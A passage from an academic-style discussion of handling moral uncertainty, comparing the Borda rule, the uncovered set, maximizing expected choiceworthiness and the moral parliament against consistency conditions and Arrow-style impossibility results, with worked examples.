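| A against C | A wins 11–5 | A wins 11–9 |
| A against D | D wins 11–5 | D wins 15–5 |
| B against C | B wins 12–4 | B wins 12–8 |
| B against D | B wins 9–7 | D wins 11–9 |
| C against D | C wins 10–6 | C wins 14–6 |

MacAskill and colleagues apply the Simpson–Kramer method, a Condorcet method that selects the option whose worst defeat is narrowest. Before credence in the last theory increases, the method selects D, which loses to C by 4/16, while every other option loses some contest by at least 6/16. Afterwards it selects B, whose two defeats are each by 2/20. The last theory ranks D above B, so increasing credence in that theory has led the method to select an option that the theory ranks lower.

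Tarsney argues that the uncovered set mostly avoids this objection. Before the change, B covers C, because B beats C and the only option that beats B (A) also beats C. No option covers A, B or D, so Jane may choose any of them. After the change, D beats B. Since D is also the only option that beats A, A now covers B. B no longer covers C, because D beats B but not C. Jane may now choose A, C or D. The change has replaced B with C, which the theory that gained credence ranks highest, so the result is no worse according to that theory.

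### What "mostly" leaves open

Jane still has to pick one option. Suppose she bombs the factory when that is eligible and otherwise bombs the hospital. Then she bombs the factory before the change and the hospital after it, so more credence in thoroughgoing non-consequentialism has led her to the option that theory ranks last. She could avoid this by always choosing D when it is eligible, but no fixed order of preference will work in every case, because combining one with the uncovered set gives a Condorcet method that picks a single winner, and Moulin's theorem applies to it. The uncovered set does better than other Condorcet methods partly because it leaves the choice among eligible options to the agent.

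Raising the credence of a view can also remove its first choice from the uncovered set. Suppose Jason adds a fourth view, on which the job should go to whoever needs it most, and which ranks A>C>B. He gives it 10% credence and reduces the other three in proportion, to 27%, 27% and 36%. The cycle remains, and he may hire any of the three candidates. If the fourth view rises to 20%, the others fall to 24%, 24% and 32%. C now beats B by 52 to 48 and still beats A by 56 to 44, so he must hire C and may no longer hire A, the fourth view's first choice.

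The fourth view has also eliminated the applicant it ranked last, so whether this result is worse depends on how we compare sets. It is worse for an optimist, who judges a set by its best member, but better for a pessimist, who judges it by its worst. Brandt and colleagues proved that with four or more options, no set-valued Condorcet method can always avoid the paradox for optimists when there are 17 or more voters, or for pessimists when there are 14 or more. They also report that common Condorcet methods can avoid it when voters' preferences over sets are incomplete, which is a reasonable description of a moral theory that ranks options but not sets of options.

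Even this defence depends on how incomplete the comparisons are. On the economist Peter Fishburn's way of comparing sets, a set gets worse if every option that drops out ranks above every option that stays, and every option that stays ranks above every newcomer. In *Strategic Abstention based on Preference Extensions*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2019) considered rules that depend only on which option wins each contest and never select an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that with at least five options and seven voters, all such rules suffer from the no-show paradox on Fishburn's comparison. The uncovered set is one of these rules, so counting a theory can make the result worse for that theory by Fishburn's standard.

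In a later paper, Tarsney narrows Updating Consistency to require only that raising credence in a theory never removes that theory's favourite from the selected options. Jason's fourth view shows that the uncovered set violates even this version. The equivalent condition for elections is positive involvement, and *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) lists the uncovered set among the rules that fail it. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) reach a related result for rules that depend only on each ranking's share of the vote, as any rule for credences does. With three candidates, the only such Condorcet methods that avoid the no-show paradox are versions of Simpson–Kramer that may break its ties. The uncovered set is not one of them, because it keeps all three options in a cycle however large the margins of defeat.

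Some Condorcet methods do protect favourites. Simpson–Kramer satisfies positive involvement, according to *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024), and so does the method that *Split Cycle* (2020) introduces. Split Cycle discards the narrowest victory in every cycle and selects the options that remain undefeated. It would have Jason hire C at his original credences, as MacAskill recommends, and it compares margins of credence without adding them. But it doesn't satisfy the broader condition that MacAskill and colleagues state. In Jane's case it moves from D to B, as Simpson–Kramer does.

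How much this matters depends on whether any plausible rule can satisfy Updating Consistency in general. Tarsney doubts it, and argues that MacAskill's method fails when the agent is also uncertain about the facts. Suppose an agent has 4/7 credence in an ordinal theory that ranks A>B>C, and 3/7 in a cardinal theory that assigns them values of 0, 10 and 20. After rescaling, the two theories' scores are equally spread out, so the more probable theory prevails and A wins. She then gives 2/9 credence to a new possibility, in which the cardinal theory is true but the facts are different and the values are 20, 10 and 0. Her other credences shrink in proportion, to 4/9 and 3/9. The cardinal theory now has 5/9 of her credence, and its expected values are 8, 10 and 12, so C wins. A therefore loses because she gave credence to a possibility in which A is best.

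Tarsney gives another example that involves only moral uncertainty. An agent has 4/7 credence in a cardinal theory that assigns A, B and C the values 1, 0 and 0, and 3/7 in another that assigns them 0, 1 and 0. MacAskill's method selects A. She then gives 30% credence to a third theory, comparable with the first, that assigns the same values to A and B but minus a billion to C. The method rescales the first and third theories together, and C's value is so low that the rescaling leaves these theories almost no influence over the choice between A and B. The method now selects B, although theories with 70% of her credence rank A first.

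These examples weaken the objection, since a defender of the Borda rule can't reject Condorcet methods for violating a condition that MacAskill's full method also violates. The objection still applies to an agent who is sure of the facts and believes only in ordinal theories, because for her the Borda rule satisfies Updating Consistency and the uncovered set does not. But the violation in Jason's case is less perverse than it looks. C wins because the fourth view prefers C to B, and his extra credence in that view is just enough for C to beat B instead of losing to it.

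## What each method gives up: voting rules, expected choiceworthiness and the moral parliament

Updating Consistency does not settle the choice between the Borda rule and the uncovered set, and both rules have drawbacks because they use only rankings. MEC and the moral parliament, in which delegates for each theory bargain before they vote, use more information but have other drawbacks. The table compares all four methods against Arrow's conditions.

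| Method | What theories must provide | Complete, transitive ranking | Weak Pareto | IIA | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda rule | Rankings | Yes | Yes | No | Until one theory has over two-thirds of the credence (with three options) |
| Uncovered set | Rankings | No, only a set of eligible options | Yes | No | Until one theory has over half the credence |
| MEC | Amounts that are comparable between theories | Yes | Yes | Yes, if applied to amounts | Yes |
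| Moral parliament | Amounts within each theory | No | Yes, within a single decision | No | Yes, if a compromise is available |

Under either voting rule, a third option can change how two others compare. With three options, the Borda rule's threshold is two-thirds because a theory that ranks A just above B favours A by one step, while the other theories can favour B by at most two. With ten options, the threshold rises to 90%.

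### Amounts instead of ranks

Jason's hiring decision shows what MEC gains by using amounts of choiceworthiness. Suppose each of his three views assigns 10 to its first choice, 5 to its second and 0 to its last, and that these numbers are comparable across views. C then has an expected choiceworthiness of 5.5, A has 5 and B has 4.5. If A withdraws, C still beats B by 5.5 to 4.5, because neither score depends on A. The Borda rule also selects C from the three, but its scores change when A withdraws. Views with 60% of Jason's credence rank B above C, so B then wins by 20 to −20.

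MEC therefore satisfies a version of IIA on which the comparison of two options depends only on how choiceworthy they are according to each theory. It violates Arrow's version, on which the comparison depends only on how each theory ranks the two options, but Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that take rankings as their input.

As Amartya Sen's result implies, this way out works only if the amounts are comparable between theories. Suppose we triple the values that non-consequentialism assigns, to 30 for B, 15 for C and 0 for A. This changes neither the view's ranking nor the relative sizes of the gaps between options. But B now wins with 10.5, against 8.5 for C and 5 for A. Any multiplier above 5/3 puts B first. Jason therefore can't apply MEC until he knows how much qualifications matter if non-consequentialism is true, compared with how much the benefit to society matters if consequentialism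 is true.

He could avoid this question by rescaling all three views to have the same variance, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend for cardinal theories that are not comparable. Tripling one view's values would then make no difference. But if A withdrew, he would have to rescale the views over the two remaining applicants. The gap between B and C would then be the same size on every view, and B would win by 60 to 40. Without comparisons between theories, he still faces the Borda rule's problem even when he uses the amounts.

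Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. Prioritarianism resembles utilitarianism but gives more weight to benefiting people who are worse off. Both imply that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, which seems to provide a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues test this idea on a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length. If a drug gives a 16-year-old nine more years, the gain is 9 for utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 for prioritarianism. For a 64-year-old, the gains are 9 and about 0.54. So one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and more than 16 in the second.

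MEC also avoids dictatorship in a way that many people find troubling. No theory is guaranteed to decide the verdict, because a rival with very little credence outweighs it if enough is at stake. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, MEC favours the policy unless the agent's credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 12 billion. A different exchange rate between the units only changes how large the population increase must be for total utilitarianism to decide the verdict.

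MEC is guaranteed to respect unanimity only if it uses the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, drop this assumption for a firefighting robot that can save either a hospital's scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot gives a theory less credence for a particular action when the circumstances make the theory's assessment of that action unreliable. In one example, two forms of utilitarianism value saving the insulin at 1 and 4, and saving the patient at 0 and 3, so both favour the insulin. But the robot's credences in them are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient, so the patient wins by 2.61 to 2.2. The change in credences causes this reversal, since with 0.6 and 0.4 for both actions the insulin would win by 2.2 to 1.2. Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds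 within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

### Removing an option that was not selected

Contraction Consistency requires that removing unselected options never changes which options are selected. The Borda rule violates it in Jason's case, where removing A changes the selection from C to B. MacAskill and colleagues say they are unsure how serious this violation is. Scoring each option against all possible options would avoid the problem, but they think nobody could then work out an option's score. They also reject two reasons for accepting Contraction Consistency.

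One reason is the threat of a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. Between two options, the Borda rule picks the one favored by the majority of credence. If Jason has chosen B, he will therefore swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, even if the last swap costs a small fee. He ends up with B again but has lost the fee. MacAskill and colleagues point to work by Arif Ahmed, who argues that agents with cyclical preferences can avoid such losses. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that even a minimal form of backward induction, reasoning from the last choice to the first, defeats Ahmed's argument.

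The other reason is tactical voting. If the virtue theory could misreport its ranking by placing B above A, the Borda rule would select B, which the theory ranks second, instead of C, which it ranks last. But moral theories, unlike voters, can't do this. Even if both replies succeed, they show only that violating the condition doesn't expose Jason to these harms. They don't explain why A's withdrawal should affect whether B or C gets the job.

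The uncovered set can violate Contraction Consistency too, though Jason's case can't show this because all three applicants are eligible. Suppose an agent divides her credence equally among three theories, which rank five options as follows:

- W > Y > X > V > Z
- X > V > W > Z > Y
- Z > Y > V > W > X

W covers Z, because W beats Z and V, the only option that beats W, also beats Z. Nothing covers the other four options, so she may choose any of them. Y beats X but doesn't cover it, because Z beats Y and loses to X. If Z becomes unavailable, the only option that beats Y is W, which also beats X. Y then covers X, and she may no longer choose X.

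This violation is milder than the Borda rule's. Removing ineligible options can shrink the eligible set, but it can't make another ineligible option eligible, because some eligible option still covers each one that remains. Under the Borda rule, a rejected option can become eligible, as B does in Jason's case.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe an imaginary assembly where delegates represent each theory in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord favour this voting rule, called proportional chances voting, because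 it gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority.

A lottery could still select an option that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real legislators would soon notice the deception, but an agent can stipulate that her imaginary delegates don't know about it.

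Suppose 70 delegates represent a theory that values A at 10 and B at 1, while 30 represent a theory that values A at 1 and B at 10. Both theories value a compromise, M, at 6. If every delegate votes for their favourite, the lottery has an expected value of 7.3 for the larger party and 3.7 for the smaller. If 30 delegates from each party switch to M, A has a 40% chance and M has 60%, which raises the expected values to 7.6 and 4. M now has the most votes, so the agent chooses it.

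If these values are comparable, MEC chooses A, and it would choose M only if the agent's credence in each theory were between 4/9 and 5/9. Newberry and Ord argue more generally that MEC tends to choose extreme options over compromises. But their own procedure can also pass over a compromise. If both theories valued M at 5, no exchange of votes could benefit both parties, and delegates who maximize expected value would not agree on M.

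These bargains don't require comparisons between theories. Multiplying all the smaller party's values by a thousand would not change which deals it accepts, so a theory can't dominate the parliament by assigning enormous stakes. But delegates need to know how much better one option is than another on their own theory, because they have to compare lotteries. In Julia's original case, utilitarianism has 35 delegates, common-sense morality 34 and deontology 31. Utilitarianism and deontology both rank a retrial second. If we score each theory's best option 1 and its worst 0, their delegates can both gain by switching votes to a retrial only if its scores on the two theories add up to more than 1. An ordinal theory provides no such score, so the parliament needs the kind of information that, in Tarsney's view, we invent when we use the Borda rule.

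The moral parliament also faces Arrow's problem. Newberry and Ord count votes at the last step instead of using a lottery, which might seem to avoid the problem because no theory is certain to prevail. Bargaining takes into account how much better one option is than another under each theory, but these amounts are not comparable between theories, and Sen showed that such amounts are not enough to avoid the problem. If Julia's delegates fail to reach a deal, conviction wins with 35 votes. If the law then rules out acquittal, the deontological delegates vote for a retrial, which wins by 65 to 35. So the parliament also violates Contraction Consistency. With only two options and no other decisions to trade votes on, the majority wins, and the parliament's choices can form a cycle like Jason's. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect.

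*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes Nash voting, a related procedure for artificial agents. Each theory receives a budget of votes to spend for or against actions over a series of decisions. According to the paper, this probably satisfies IIA but not weak Pareto, because theories competing for influence can reach a result worse for all of them.

### Decisions made one at a time

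Voting on each decision separately can also produce a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below another available sequence. In Tarsney's example, there are three equally probable theories and three decisions, each between two options. In every decision, two theories favour one option by 1 point and the third favours the other by 10. Each theory is in the minority once. Always following the majority gives a total of 2 points on each theory, while always following the minority gives 10. Since every theory ranks the second sequence higher, the result requires no comparisons between theories. It counts against any rule that follows the majority when there are two options, including Tarsney's own uncovered set.

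Gustafsson shows that the same thing can happen when an agent's credences change. Suppose she is evenly divided between two cardinal theories and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the theory that gained credence and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. The Borda rule picks the option that the more probable theory ranks higher, so she will take the first option whichever theory the argument supports. But if a given theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument supports it. On either theory, then, the expected value of her plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 she could have had for certain.

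She could commit to the safer option in advance, but Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore new moral evidence when she came to choose. Equalizing the variance of the two theories doesn't help either, because with two options it also favours the more probable theory. MEC avoids the problem if the agent always uses the same exchange rate between the theories, even an arbitrary one. Gustafsson therefore concludes that MEC might still be the best approach, although he doubts that any exchange rate has a good justification.

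This argument doesn't apply to merely ordinal theories, because they assign no expected values, but Tarsney's example can be adapted to them. Suppose each theory ranks whole sequences of choices, and ranks every sequence that follows it in the decision where it is in the minority above every sequence that doesn't. Every theory then ranks the majority's sequence below the alternative, and this requires only ordinal rankings. An agent could avoid this result by voting on whole sequences, since neither the Borda rule nor the uncovered set selects an option that every theory ranks below another. But she would have to foresee her later decisions. Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty with the parliament, and observe that a single vote on everything an agent will ever do would be too complex to offer much guidance.

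### Combining similar theories first

Many agents believe partly in theories that MEC can compare and partly in theories that it can't. Tarsney tentatively proposes a two-stage method for them. The agent first groups theories that suit the same rule and uses that rule to combine them. She then combines the results with the remaining theories, using a rule that needs only the information they all provide.

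In his example, a truck with failed brakes is heading for five people, and Betty can save them only by destroying it, which would kill the innocent driver and destroy the priceless art on board. Betty has 30% credence in hedonism, which values destroying the truck at −30 and doing nothing at −100. She has another 30% in a comparable theory that also counts aesthetic value and assigns −230 and −100. A duty-based theory with 25% of her credence requires her to destroy the truck, and another with 15% forbids it. If she counts the four theories separately, destroying the truck wins by 55% to 45%. If she first applies MEC to the two comparable theories, doing nothing scores −60 and destroying the truck −78. Their combined 60% then counts in favour of doing nothing, which wins overall by 75% to 25%. The two-stage method takes account of how much more is at stake on the aesthetic theory, without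 assigning numerical values to the options on the duty-based theories.

MacAskill and colleagues object that such methods violate Updating Consistency. In their case, an agent gives some credence to a second cardinal theory, which ranks A first and is comparable with one she already believes. She combines the two cardinal theories before weighing them against the ordinal theory that had made A win. Together they favour C and outweigh the ordinal theory, so C now wins, even though the theory she added ranks A first. Tarsney replies that MacAskill's method violates the condition too, which he shows by adapting their case into an example about uncertain facts.

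The dispute matters for the uncovered set because this method produces no scores to add to the amounts that cardinal theories provide. An agent who uses it for ordinal theories and MEC for comparable ones therefore needs more than one stage. MacAskill and colleagues count this as a further reason to prefer the Borda rule, whose scores can enter a single calculation. In response to Tarsney's case, they tentatively suggest averaging over moral and factual possibilities together. But this overrides any theory with its own rule for handling risk. If a theory requires agents to guard against the worst outcome, for example, their method still averages that theory's outcomes by probability.
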